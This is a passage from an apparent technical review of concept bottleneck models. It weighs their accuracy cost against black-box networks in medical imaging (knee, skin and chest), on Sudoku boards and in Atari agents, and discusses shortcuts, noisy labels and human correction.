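The 12.4-point gap is measured against a side-channel model instead of a black box, so it is not an ordinary accuracy gap. *Morphology-Aware KOA Classification* (2025) allows a rough comparison with black boxes. It lists earlier networks with accuracies from 53.4% to 72.4% on a split of the same size, which puts the signs-only model about 18 points behind the best of them. A model using a graph of the knee's shape reached 74.9% without the rest of the image and 80.8% with it. Shape alone can therefore support accurate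 grading, though the graph isn't a list of signs that a radiologist could correct.

Irfan and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of their 50-number summary, not to interpretability itself. Their measurements support this. Two specialists annotated only 400 to 500 images for each sign. The joint-space measurements agreed closely with manual ones, but the spur detector's kappa averaged 0.38 across four sites and was only 0.10 at the worst. The sclerosis detector had an AUC of 0.61, so in practice the signs-only model has one well-measured concept, joint space. A predictor using joint space alone reached a kappa of 0.610; spurs added 0.018 and sclerosis added 0.001.

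The deployed model also relies on joint space. When the researchers set the joint-space features to zero, it recognised none of the grade 4 knees, down from 88%, while its results for early grades barely changed. They take this as evidence that the model follows clinical logic. But the features are standardised, so setting them to zero replaces a severely narrowed joint's measurements with average ones. The test shows that the model responds to a false measurement, but not that the image features lack the same information.

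Koh and colleagues trained their concept predictor on more than 21,000 annotated x-rays, about fifty times as many as Irfan and colleagues used for each sign. This may explain the difference in results, since a concept bottleneck model that uses the signs defining the grade may lose little accuracy if it has enough annotations to learn to detect them. The two studies also differ in image size, number of grades and choice of model, so the number of annotations may not be the only cause.

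Neither study tested its model on patients from outside the OAI. *KneeFS-Net* (Alam, Mahi and colleagues, 2026) included such a test for a black-box model, whose kappa was 0.863 on OAI x-rays, 0.803 at a hospital in Bangladesh and 0.656 on images from a Bangladeshi teleradiology service. The drop of 0.21 on the teleradiology images is as large as the gap between Irfan and colleagues' two models. The OAI results don't show whether a bottleneck model's kappa would drop more or less than a black box's on outside images.

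### Skin diagnoses that the visible signs only suggest

Dermatologists examine moles with a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope and look for signs such as an irregular pigment network or a blue-whitish veil. Derm7pt, a dataset of 2,022 images, records seven of these signs from an established checklist. A biopsy determines whether a mole is a melanoma, so even a perfect reading of the checklist can give the wrong diagnosis.

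The signs are also hard to detect. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reports mean concept AUCs of 0.822 and 0.849 for two models on Derm7pt, while bottleneck models of birds reach about 0.97 with class-level labels. The Derm7pt figures may overstate the models' performance, because they count any pigment network as present, whether typical or atypical. The atypical form points to melanoma, so a model could score well without making the distinction that a dermatologist needs.

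Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, measured how much diagnostic information annotated skin concepts contain, separately from how well a model can detect them. They combined four datasets into SkinLex, which has 20,411 records and 48 yes-or-no concepts, such as "plaque", "scale" and "brown". They trained the same kind of classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, on the annotated concepts and on features from DINOv3, a frozen general-purpose image network, to predict which of nine broad categories a skin condition belongs to.

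| Input to the classifier | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 48 annotated concepts | 0.856 | 0.324 |
| Frozen image features | 0.891 | 0.376 |
| Gap | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.111 |

Average precision summarises the share of flagged cases that belong to a category as the classifier flags more cases. Both gaps belong to the missing-information part of the accuracy gap because the classifier received the annotations, whereas a full bottleneck would also make detection errors. The image features came from a network not trained for dermatology, so a fine-tuned black box would probably widen the gap further.

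Some of the missing information may have been lost in annotation. For 11,364 of the records, slightly more than half, a language model extracted the concepts from captions or descriptions written by experts. Wermelinger and colleagues warn that this method can mark a sign as absent because the writer didn't mention it. The captions could also hint at the diagnosis, if a writer who knew it mentioned mainly the signs that fit. The same language model sorted more than 6,000 diagnostic names into the nine categories. Nearly three quarters of the records are in the "inflammatory" category and only 465 are melanomas, so the result provides little evidence about melanoma.

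The concepts need to be varied. Shape or colour concepts alone gave AUCs of at most about 0.71, compared with 0.83 for all 48 concepts on the same resampled data. Some concepts still overlap, since the researchers could remove 18 without a significant drop in AUC, but only 8 without a drop in average precision.

When software generates the concepts for skin images, their names may not describe clinical signs. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* shows explanations from several methods on ISIC 2018, a collection of skin lesion images. A version of VLG-CBM predicted melanoma mainly from the concept "cancer", and DN-CBM's explanation for a melanoma prediction included "magnesium" and "ted". A concept called "cancer" can keep the accuracy gap small because it nearly restates the diagnosis, but it doesn't help a dermatologist understand why the model predicted melanoma.

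### Chest findings and diagnoses from the same report

Radiologists rarely annotate chest x-rays finding by finding. The two largest sources of concept labels, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, rely on software that searches written reports. If a report doesn't mention a finding, its value is unknown. In their survey of concept datasets, Skirzyński and colleagues found noisy, missing and subjective labels in CheXpert. They also list atelectasis (partial lung collapse) as an example of a CheXpert concept, but other studies use it as a diagnosis to predict, so the distinction between concept and label isn't always clear.

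A concept bottleneck model outperformed its black-box baseline by a wide margin in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026), a study of 40,083 MIMIC-CXR images and reports. A radiologist chose the model's 11 concepts, which included "mass", "consolidation" and "enlarged heart". An Inception-v3 network predicted the concepts, and three label predictors turned them into six labels, such as pneumonia or cardiac failure. The baseline was another Inception-v3 trained directly on the labels.

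| Model | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 0.683 | 0.612 |
| Decision tree on the concepts | 0.736 | 0.680 |
| Causal model with learned links | 0.763 | 0.685 |
| Causal model with the radiologist's links | 0.797 | 0.711 |

F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags.

The causal models reason from disease to finding, as in older diagnostic software. For each disease j and finding k, a number η between 0 and 1 gives the chance that the disease produces the finding. A further number λ covers findings with no listed cause. The probability of seeing finding k is then

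$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1 - \lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j = 1}(1 - \eta_{jk}).$$

Suppose pneumonia causes opacities (cloudy areas) with probability 0.6, cardiac failure causes them with probability 0.5, and λ is 0.1. A patient with both diseases has opacities with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.82. To diagnose a patient, the model applies Bayes' rule to every combination of diseases and finds which best explain the predicted findings. The most accurate version allows only links that a radiologist considered plausible.

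The choice of label predictor changes AUC by 6 points. All three predictors receive the same concept scores, so concept detection and missing information cannot explain the difference. Anyone who measured the gap with the decision tree would have mistaken part of the tree's weakness for a weakness of the concepts.

The accuracy gap is −11 points for the best model, but this is a poor estimate of what the bottleneck contributes. The concept predictor and the baseline use the same type of network, which could in principle learn the whole chain from image to diagnosis, so the baseline must have failed to learn something it could have learned. Some concepts also come close to naming the label. "Infection" and "pneumonitis" have strong links to pneumonia in the radiologist's table, so training on them gives the network several near-copies of the label.

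Rafferty and colleagues used lists of phrases to extract the concepts and the labels from the same reports. If the software misreads "cannot exclude consolidation or pneumonia", it may record both consolidation and pneumonia as present. Such shared mistakes would make the true concepts look unusually informative about the label and would exaggerate the benefit of correcting the model's predicted concepts. They are less likely to explain the bottleneck's lead over the baseline, because both models make their predictions from the x-ray, without the report's wording.

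The researchers also removed many X-rays with no relevant finding before they split the data, so F1 would differ at the disease rates found in a hospital. The test images come from the same collection as the training images.

Other chest X-ray results compare concept bottleneck models only with each other, so they don't measure the accuracy gap with unconstrained networks. For example, *Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.76 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.83 on CheXpert, better than earlier bottleneck models.

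A black box's advantage on chest x-rays may also come from cues that doctors would not want it to use. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a model on separating normal from abnormal x-rays in CheXpert. One of the model's most important concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Their presence shows that a doctor already suspected an illness. A bottleneck restricted to anatomical findings could not use this cue and might score lower on similar patients, but its accuracy could drop less at hospitals that use the equipment differently.

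### KnoBo on familiar and shifted images

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility with Knowledge-enhanced Bottlenecks, or KnoBo. Given passages from medical articles, GPT-4 writes 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows ground-glass opacity. Another language model answers each question for the reports in MIMIC-CXR, and these answers become training labels for the concept detectors. Skin images have no comparable reports, so GPT-4V, which accepts images, wrote captions for 56,590 of them.

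A linear layer turns the concept scores into a diagnosis. A language model decides in advance whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis, recorded as +1 or −1 in a matrix W_prior. During training, the extra penalty

$$\mathcal L_{prior} = \frac{1}{N N_C}\,\lVert \tanh(W) - W_{prior} \rVert_1$$

pulls the learned weights W towards those signs, where N is the number of diagnoses and N_C the number of concepts. A model that learned from biased data to treat lung collapse as a sign of health would pay for it here.

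To create a shift, the researchers built ten datasets with a misleading cue. In one, malignant lesions come from one hospital and benign lesions from another. The "familiar" images keep this pairing and the "shifted" images reverse it, so a model that classifies by hospital gets the shifted images wrong. The researchers also used ten ordinary datasets with random splits. The table gives average accuracies for KnoBo and two black-box baselines, a fine-tuned vision transformer and a linear probe on frozen features.

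| Images | Fine-tuned (%) | Linear probe (%) | KnoBo (%) | Gap to fine-tuned | Gap to probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, familiar | 96.7 | 95.2 | 89.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Chest, shifted | 17.0 | 30.7 | 58.8 | −41.8 | −28.1 |
| Chest, ordinary | 70.2 | 73.8 | 73.1 | −2.9 | 0.7 |
| Skin, familiar | 95.6 | 91.9 | 86.0 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| Skin, shifted | 47.6 | 52.1 | 70.5 | −22.9 | −18.4 |
| Skin, ordinary | 84.3 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

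Yang and colleagues describe the loss on familiar images as small, which understates a drop of 7 to 10 points. But part of that loss arises because the fine-tuned model used shortcuts. Its 96.7% on familiar chest x-rays includes cases it got right from the patient's position or the source of the image. The ordinary datasets give a better estimate of how much accuracy the bottleneck loses. On those, it was about as accurate as the probe for chest x-rays and clearly less accurate than either baseline for skin images. The researchers suggest that the skin detectors were worse because there was no large dataset with real descriptions to train them on.

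The gains on shifted images also need cautious interpretation. Each task has two possible answers, so the black box's 17% accuracy is far below chance and shows how heavily it relied on the misleading cue. Few real changes between hospitals would reverse a correlation completely, as these tests do. KnoBo's 58.8% isn't far above chance either. On the datasets that confound disease with age or position, it scored below chance, at 38.8% and 45.3%, so its concept scores must still have carried information about those cues.

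Another baseline helps separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of the medical knowledge. It fine-tunes the vision transformer on the same concept labels but classifies from ordinary features. On shifted chest X-rays it reached 55.1%, a gain of 38 points over the fine-tuned black box, compared with KnoBo's 42. On skin images it reached 59.1%, about half of KnoBo's gain. The bottleneck therefore adds little protection beyond concept training on chest X-rays, but considerably more on skin images. A hybrid model did no better than the linear probe on shifted images, because its side channel let the misleading cue back in.

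The hospital-shift test used images from the same two hospitals as training, Barcelona and Vienna, but reversed which hospital was paired with which diagnosis. KnoBo's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 77.5%, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 99.2% to 10.0%. The ordinary chest datasets are closer to a test of transfer in one respect, because the concept detectors were trained on MIMIC-CXR and then scored X-rays from other collections. However, the researchers still retrained the final layer on each collection.

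Two medical students rated samples of the concepts from 1 to 4. The concepts used in the main results averaged 3.70 for relevance to diagnosis on chest X-rays and 3.83 on skin images, but only 2.77 and 3.20 for whether a person could verify them from the image. A question drawn from a medical article may be relevant to diagnosis but impossible to answer from a single image.

### Noisy labels, small test sets and AUC

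Mistakes in test labels can make an accuracy gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a yes-or-no label is wrong at random with probability e. A model whose real accuracy is a will then have a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the measured accuracy gap between two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, so with 10% wrong labels, a real gap of 10 points appears as 8. This assumes that neither model can predict the mistakes. If a radiologist systematically overlooks faint spurs, a black box can learn to do the same, while a bottleneck trained on carefully annotated spurs would lose measured accuracy because its correct predictions disagree with the radiologist's labels.

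Knee osteoarthritis grades are noisy. *Artificial Intelligence Model Assists Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis via Determination of K-L Grade* cites a reliability of only 0.67 to 0.73 when the same reader grades the same knee twice. The Osteoarthritis Initiative reduced this noise by having two readers grade each x-ray and a third settle important disagreements. It used a similar procedure for joint space narrowing, but only one reader recorded each of the other signs. Most of the concepts in Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model therefore had less reliable labels than the grade, yet the model matched the unconstrained network.

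Several skin results are based on very few images. If researchers set aside 40 of PH2's 200 images for testing, each image changes accuracy by 2.5 points, and an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of nearly five points. One of the five ordinary skin datasets used for KnoBo has only 20 test images, so each one changes the five-dataset average by one point. The 0.7-point gap on ordinary chest X-rays is also too small to distinguish from zero, since one of those datasets has 175 test images in seven classes.

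AUC, the usual measure in medical studies, averages over every possible threshold, while a clinic uses only one. Suppose two invented melanoma models both have an AUC of 0.75. At a threshold that flags 10% of benign moles, model A catches 60% of melanomas and model B only 20%. At a threshold that flags half the benign moles, B catches all of them and A catches 78%. The AUC gap between the models is zero, but a clinic that must limit unnecessary biopsies needs A, while one that must not miss a cancer needs B.

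SkinLex shows a milder version of the same problem. Using concepts instead of image features loses 9% of the image features' advantage over guessing when measured by AUC, but 20% when measured by average precision. Average precision is more relevant for a rare diagnosis such as melanoma, because it reflects how many of the patients flagged by the model have the disease.

### Where the bottleneck has been close to free

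The table gathers the most useful comparison from each study. Negative gaps favour the concept model.

| Task and study | Source of concepts and their labels | Baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee grade, Koh and colleagues | Radiologists | Same network without concepts | −0.006 RMSE |
| Knee grade, Irfan and colleagues | Two specialists, few images | Signs plus image features | 12.4 points of accuracy |
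| Skin category, Wermelinger and colleagues | Experts, partly extracted by a language model | Frozen image features | 3.5 points of AUC |
| Skin lesions, Yang and colleagues | Language models | Fine-tuned network | 6.2 points of accuracy |
| Chest diagnosis, Rafferty and colleagues | Radiologist's list, extracted by software | Same type of network | −11 points of AUC |
| Chest diagnosis, Yang and colleagues | Language models | Linear probe | 0.7 points of accuracy |

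None of these comparisons trained a complete model at one set of hospitals and tested it unchanged at another.

Knee grading with plentiful expert annotations is the clearest case in which the bottleneck has not reduced accuracy. The comparison uses the same network, a large test set, concepts recorded for individual x-rays, and a training scheme that limits leakage. Chest x-rays come next, but with weaker evidence. KnoBo's near-zero gap depends on soft scores for machine-written concepts, which may contain more information than the concepts' names suggest, and Rafferty and colleagues' large advantage is probably due in large part to a weak baseline. In these comparisons, the bottleneck has noticeably reduced accuracy in skin diagnosis, because the annotated concepts lack some of the information in the image and detecting them adds errors.

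The knee result also depends on what a doctor wants to predict. A bottleneck model can reproduce the Kellgren-Lawrence grade with little loss of accuracy because the grade summarises the signs. Some patients have severe pain although their x-rays show little damage by the usual signs, and others have visible damage but little pain. If the label were the patient's pain or later need for surgery, an unconstrained network might find useful information in the x-ray that the ten signs leave out, and the same bottleneck model could then be substantially less accurate than the network.

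## When concept supervision makes the bottleneck more accurate

A concept bottleneck can't add information to an image, so with unlimited training data an unconstrained network should be at least as accurate. But real training sets are limited, and concept labels can help a network learn from them. On the knee x-rays, for example, the bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the unconstrained network. Koh and colleagues, who trained those models, also calculated the advantage in a simplified case.

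### A linear model of the advantage

In their analysis, the input X is a vector of d independent, normally distributed numbers. Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise, and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus more noise:

$$C = XB + \epsilon_1, \qquad Y = Cb + \epsilon_2.$$

The noise has variance σ_C² in each concept and σ_Y² in the label. To simplify the algebra, the weight vectors that define the concepts have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and b also has length one.

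The black box fits Y directly to X by least squares. The independent bottleneck fits C to X, and separately fits Y to C. A model's excess error is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples grows, both models' excess errors shrink towards zero, but their ratio approaches a limit that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{excess error of bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of black box}} \le \frac{\sigma_C^2 + (k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}.$$

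The black box estimates d weights from labels with both kinds of noise. The bottleneck uses data with only concept noise to learn how the input relates to the concepts. Label noise affects only the bottleneck's k weights between the concepts and the label, which gives the factor k/d.

Suppose there are 10 concepts and 1,000 input dimensions. If the label noise has ten times the variance of the concept noise, the bound is (1 + 0.01 × 10)/11, or 0.10. If the concept noise has ten times the variance of the label noise, the bound is (10 + 0.01 × 1)/11, or 0.91. The bottleneck therefore helps most when there are few concepts and they are much less noisy than the label.

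A ratio of 0.10 means that the bottleneck's excess error, the part above the noise that no model can remove, is 90% lower than the black box's. The total error falls by much less. With 10,000 training examples, the black box's excess error is about 11% of the noise and the bottleneck's is about 1%, so the bottleneck's total error is only 9% lower. With 100,000 examples, the difference is less than 1%.

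In this setting the bottleneck never does worse in the limit, because the ratio can't exceed one when there are no more concepts than input dimensions. The analysis assumes that the input affects the label only through the concepts, and that the input-concept and concept-label relationships are both linear. If the concepts left out something that affects the label, the bottleneck would make errors that more data couldn't remove.

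The proof uses n examples for each of the bottleneck's two regressions, but only n in total for the black box. This difference doesn't explain the bottleneck's advantage, because the two kinds of noise are independent, so fitting both regressions to the same n examples leads to the same limit. But the bottleneck also uses k concept labels per example, which the black box isn't trained on.

The formula may also explain why the independent bottleneck was only negligibly more accurate on the knee x-rays. The true signs nearly determine the grade, so most of the uncertainty is in predicting the signs from the x-ray. This roughly resembles the case with a ratio of 0.91, but the comparison is inexact because deep networks aren't linear regressions.

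### Separating the extra labels from the bottleneck

Unlike a black box, a bottleneck model trains on concept labels and must predict the final label through the concepts. Koh and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences with a multitask control, a network that learns to predict the concepts as a side task but can use all its features to predict the final label. The table compares this control with the joint bottleneck. Negative effects are improvements.

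| Model or effect | Birds, error (%) | Knees, RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 17.5 | 0.441 |
| Multitask control | 16.2 | 0.425 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 0.418 |
| Effect of the concept labels | −1.3 | −0.016 |
| Effect of the bottleneck | +3.7 | −0.007 |
| Gap | +2.4 | −0.023 |

The multitask control has the lowest error on birds. Training with concept labels reduced the error by 1.3 points, and adding the bottleneck then raised it by 3.7 points. The bird labels are class-level, so they add no information about a photograph beyond its species name. They probably helped by teaching the network which species share attributes.

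On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck's further improvement of 0.007 is only about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the difference between runs, so these results don't establish that the bottleneck itself improves accuracy.

To show that bottlenecks are more accurate than black boxes, researchers need to compare them with an unconstrained network trained on the same concept labels. On shifted chest x-rays, an ordinary classifier trained on KnoBo's concept labels achieved most of KnoBo's gain. A developer who has concept labels and cares only about accuracy should try a multitask network first. The reason to prefer a bottleneck is that people can inspect and correct its concepts.

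*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) tested hybrid bottlenecks and concept embedding models, which learn from concept labels but also let other information through. It did not include a multitask control.

| Dataset | Black box (%) | Plain bottleneck (%) | Hybrid (%) | Concept embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 71.2 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 76.7 |
| CUB, a quarter of the concepts | 71.4 | 56.5 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
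| AwA2 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 88.2 | 91.1 |
| AwA2, a tenth of the concepts | 89.3 | 76.3 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 80.1 |
| CelebA | 25.4 | 24.2 | 35.4 | 34.9 |

The embedding model is more accurate than the black box on every dataset except CIFAR-10, while the plain bottleneck never is. The CIFAR-10 concept labels came from CLIP, and the researchers consider them noisy. This fits the idea that good concept labels improve accuracy and a strict bottleneck reduces it. However, the embedding model has a different architecture, which may explain part of its lead, and 71% is a low baseline for CUB.

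### Small training sets

Concept labels should matter most when training examples are scarce. On CUB, Koh and colleagues found that the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the black box when they trained both on few photographs, but less accurate when they used the full dataset.

*CoT Information* (2025) compares learning from final answers alone with learning that also uses the steps leading to each answer. In its simulations, labeling the intermediate steps reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The simulations used reasoning steps rather than image concepts, and the benefit depends on how much the steps reveal about the rule being learned.

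The gains on medical images are smaller and less certain. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptM3oE*, classified 199 microscope slides of children's brain tumours into four types. A language model extracted concepts such as cell density, dead tissue and protein test results from pathology reports. The main model represents each concept by a vector and adds a side path for other information. The baseline is a similar network without concepts.

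| Training slides | Without concepts (macro-F1, %) | With concepts and side paths (macro-F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4 | 66.7 |
| 100 | 77.3 | 80.0 |
| 150 | 72.7 | 84.6 |

Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the tumour types. The ten-point lead with 50 slides is weak evidence, because the scores varied widely across the five data splits. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the lead has a standard error of about 11 points. The baseline also scored lower with 150 slides than with 100, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

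In the main comparison on the full dataset, the network without concepts scored 79.9% and the concept model 77.3%. The network without concepts also led by five points on a public collection of adult brain tumours. When Wang and colleagues made the bottleneck strict by replacing the concept vectors with single scores, macro-F1 fell from about 75% to between 37% and 42%. Some of these concepts are protein markers that a pathologist can't see directly on the slide, so a strict bottleneck has to predict the tumour type from unreliable scores.

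### Birds on new backgrounds

Concept labels may also help when the test images differ from the training images. To test this, Koh and colleagues created TravelingBirds by cutting each bird out of its CUB photograph and pasting it onto a new scene, using a different type of scene for each species. One species of cuckoo, for example, always appears on a forest path in training but in a coffee shop at test time.

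The black box misidentified 62.7% of the test birds. The joint and independent bottlenecks misidentified 48.2%, and the sequential one 49.6%, so the bottlenecks were 13 to 15 percentage points more accurate. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so the training images show "black wings" against many backgrounds and the network is less likely to associate the concept with any one of them.

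The protection is only partial, as the bottlenecks' error was still at least twice as high as on ordinary CUB photographs, and their concept error also roughly doubled, to about 7%. In the training images, the type of scene identifies the species and therefore all its class-level concepts, so a concept predictor can learn to predict concepts from the background. The published comparison doesn't include the multitask control, so it can't show whether the bottleneck or the concept labels provided the protection.

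Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment. They stress that robustness depends on the concepts and on how the images change, and they don't expect an arbitrary concept list to help.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* repeated the test with newer models, including its own MixCEM, which adds information from the image to a fixed vector for each concept. With the full concept list, plain bottlenecks were more accurate than MixCEM on the new backgrounds. The researchers suggest that a fixed representation of each concept leaves less room for information about the background. This explanation is incomplete, because hybrid bottlenecks, which have unrestricted units, were also more accurate than MixCEM. MixCEM was the most accurate with a shortened concept list.

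### Shortcuts that survive the bottleneck

A bottleneck offers little protection if its concept predictor learns the shortcut. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), models had to tell odd digits from even ones after training on images in which colour was linked to the answer. The test images reversed the link, and every concept model failed. The paper's own model was designed to infer the answer from the digit instead of the colour, but its image network had still learned the shortcut. It reached about 90% accuracy only after the researchers supplied the correct digit.

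The shortcut can also be one of the concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested models on household scenes. Most training pictures of beds also showed cats, while the test pictures showed dogs. When the researchers removed the concept "cat", a linear bottleneck no longer recognised any of the beds. Similar edits had raised accuracy on average in earlier experiments by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, but removing a misleading concept helps only if the model has also learned to use relevant ones.

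A bottleneck trained to match a black-box teacher, as in *AnyBottle*, reproduces any shortcut that the teacher relies on.

### Sudoku boards and a rule with 27 parts

Concept models have their largest advantage on an artificial task whose rule is a list of separate conditions. A completed Sudoku board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Skirzyński and colleagues used these 27 conditions as concepts. They generated 1,000 pictures of boards with partly handwritten digits, half of them valid, and used 600 for training.

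Each model answered only when its estimated probability that a board was valid was close enough to zero or one, and left the other boards to a person. The researchers set the cutoff using separate validation boards, aiming for 99% of the answers to be correct. They then measured coverage, the share of test boards that the model answered.

| Model | Coverage, 50 pixels per cell (%) | Coverage, 10 pixels per cell (%) |
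|---|---|---|
| Black box | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Plain bottleneck | 79.8 | 58.8 |
| Concept embedding model | 72.5 | 36.4 |

With the sharper images, the black box answered about five of the 200 test boards and the plain bottleneck about 160. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to how the concept model divides the task. The black box learns from 600 yes-or-no labels, and an "invalid" label doesn't show which condition failed. The concept predictor learns from 16,200 labels, each about a single row, column or block. The label predictor then only has to learn that all 27 conditions must hold.

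The two models also differ in architecture and training time. The bottleneck's network combines the digits in each row, column and block before it predicts the concepts, whereas the black box is an ordinary convolutional network without this grouping. The concept predictor could train for up to 100 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the black box. A fairer test would give the black box the same grouping and training time and include a multitask control.

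Coverage at a 99% target also exaggerates differences in ordinary accuracy, so the 77-point difference in coverage does not measure the accuracy gap. A model that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over its confidence levels, would have almost no coverage.

The linear analysis predicts that noisy labels favour the bottleneck, and another experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues fits this prediction. They reversed up to 30% of the validity labels in the training data. At the highest noise level, the black box lost about 20 points of accuracy, while a bottleneck with a learned label predictor lost about five. A bottleneck that used the known Sudoku rule as its label predictor lost no accuracy.

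A rule of this kind also means that one wrong concept can make a valid board look invalid. Reducing the resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell lowered concept accuracy only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%. The researchers expect their results to carry over to tasks such as document checking, where many conditions must hold at once, but warn that their simplified tasks may overstate the savings.

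### Accuracy after human correction

Papers often compare a black box with a bottleneck whose concepts a person has corrected. In the robot experiment, the bottleneck became more accurate than the black box after such correction. These results should be kept separate from the accuracy gap, because the person adds information about the test image that the black box doesn't receive. In the extreme case, the corrections supply the answer, since someone who has checked all 27 conditions on a Sudoku board already knows whether it is valid.

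A more useful comparison is with what the person could do alone. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who corrects their knee model might do better than either would alone, but they say that showing this would take more careful studies with people.

Skirzyński and colleagues account for the person's effort by taking coverage and subtracting the average share of concepts checked per board. They call the result "work saved". The figures below are for the plain bottleneck at the higher resolution.

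| Checks allowed per unanswered board | Coverage (%) | Work saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Up to 3 | 84.0 | 81.9 |
| All 27 | 88.5 | 74.5 |

Unlimited checking increases coverage but saves less work than no checking. The standard errors are 6 to 12 points, so the exact differences are uncertain. One cause is a weak label predictor, which gives boards with two broken conditions an average probability of 0.89 of being valid, even when it has the correct concept values. As a result, about 42% of the boards it had left to a person remain unanswered after a full check.

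Correction can also reverse the ranking of two bottlenecks. On two real datasets, Skirzyński and colleagues compared a model trained on human concept labels with a label-free model that used CLIP.

| Dataset and source of concept labels | Before correction (%) | After full correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, clinicians | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Derm7pt, CLIP | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| 25 CUB species, crowdworkers | 39.6 | 70.6 |
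| 25 CUB species, CLIP | 84.8 | 44.5 |

On the 25 bird species, the model with human labels goes from 45 points behind the label-free model to 26 points ahead when both are corrected. Even after full correction, it is 14 points less accurate than the label-free model was without correction. These results come from a single training run.

The benefit also depends on which concepts the corrector gets wrong. On the robot pictures, a simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's produced 11%. The language model was right only half the time about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

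*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* proposes as a baseline a predictor that receives the same corrected concepts without the image. A corrected bottleneck should be at least as accurate, since it also has the image. On noisy images, concept embedding models often fell short of this baseline. Their vectors still contained distorted information from the image after every concept had been corrected. MixCEM reduces the image's influence when its concept predictions are uncertain. On noisy animal pictures with a short concept list, it was up to 48 points more accurate after correction than the ordinary concept embedding model.

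## The cost of concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. A concept policy is a concept bottleneck model in which f uses the concepts that g predicts to output an action instead of a label. Researchers judge the policy by its return, the total reward over an episode, such as one game.

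An agent's mistake changes what it sees next, unlike a classifier's mistake on a photograph. Suppose an agent must balance a pole for 500 steps, with a 1% chance at each step that a wrong concept makes it drop the pole. It would finish fewer than 1% of episodes (0.99 to the power 500). In a game where the agent can recover from a bad move, the same error rate might barely lower its score. Concept accuracy is therefore an even poorer guide to performance for agents than for classifiers.

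Labelling is also harder, because the agent visits different states as it improves. Early in training, an agent rarely opens a locked door, so its first attempts provide few images of an open one. A simulator can solve this by supplying the true concepts at every step. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) then adds a weighted concept loss to the ordinary reward-based loss, as joint training does for classifiers. This approach can require millions of labelled states, which is impractical if people have to label them.

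### A gap measured in returns

Returns have different scales in different games. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, while scores in Kangaroo reach the thousands. Dividing by the black box's advantage over random play makes the gaps easier to compare:

$$\text{normalised gap} = \frac{R_{\text{black-box}} - R_{\text{concept}}}{R_{\text{black-box}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

The gap is 0% if the two policies do equally well and 100% if the concept policy does no better than random actions.

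*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports returns that allow this calculation for Atari games. Its agents, SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), start from a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to act on these concepts, and the researchers convert it into a readable decision tree. The black-box agent used for comparison learns from pixels. Both agents use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm, and train on 20 million frames.

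In Pong, random play scores −20.7, the black box 16.4 and the SCoBots 17.2. The normalised gap is (16.4 − 17.2) / (16.4 + 20.7), or −2%. The 0.8-point difference is smaller than the reported spread of either agent's scores. The table gives the same calculation for all nine games, using average returns over three training runs.

| Game | Random | Black box | SCoBots | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
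| Asterix | 210 | 2,127 | 5,080 | −154% |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 102.2 | 106.6 | −6% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 90.3 | 97.1 | −8% |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 2% |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 790 | 2,777 | −269% |
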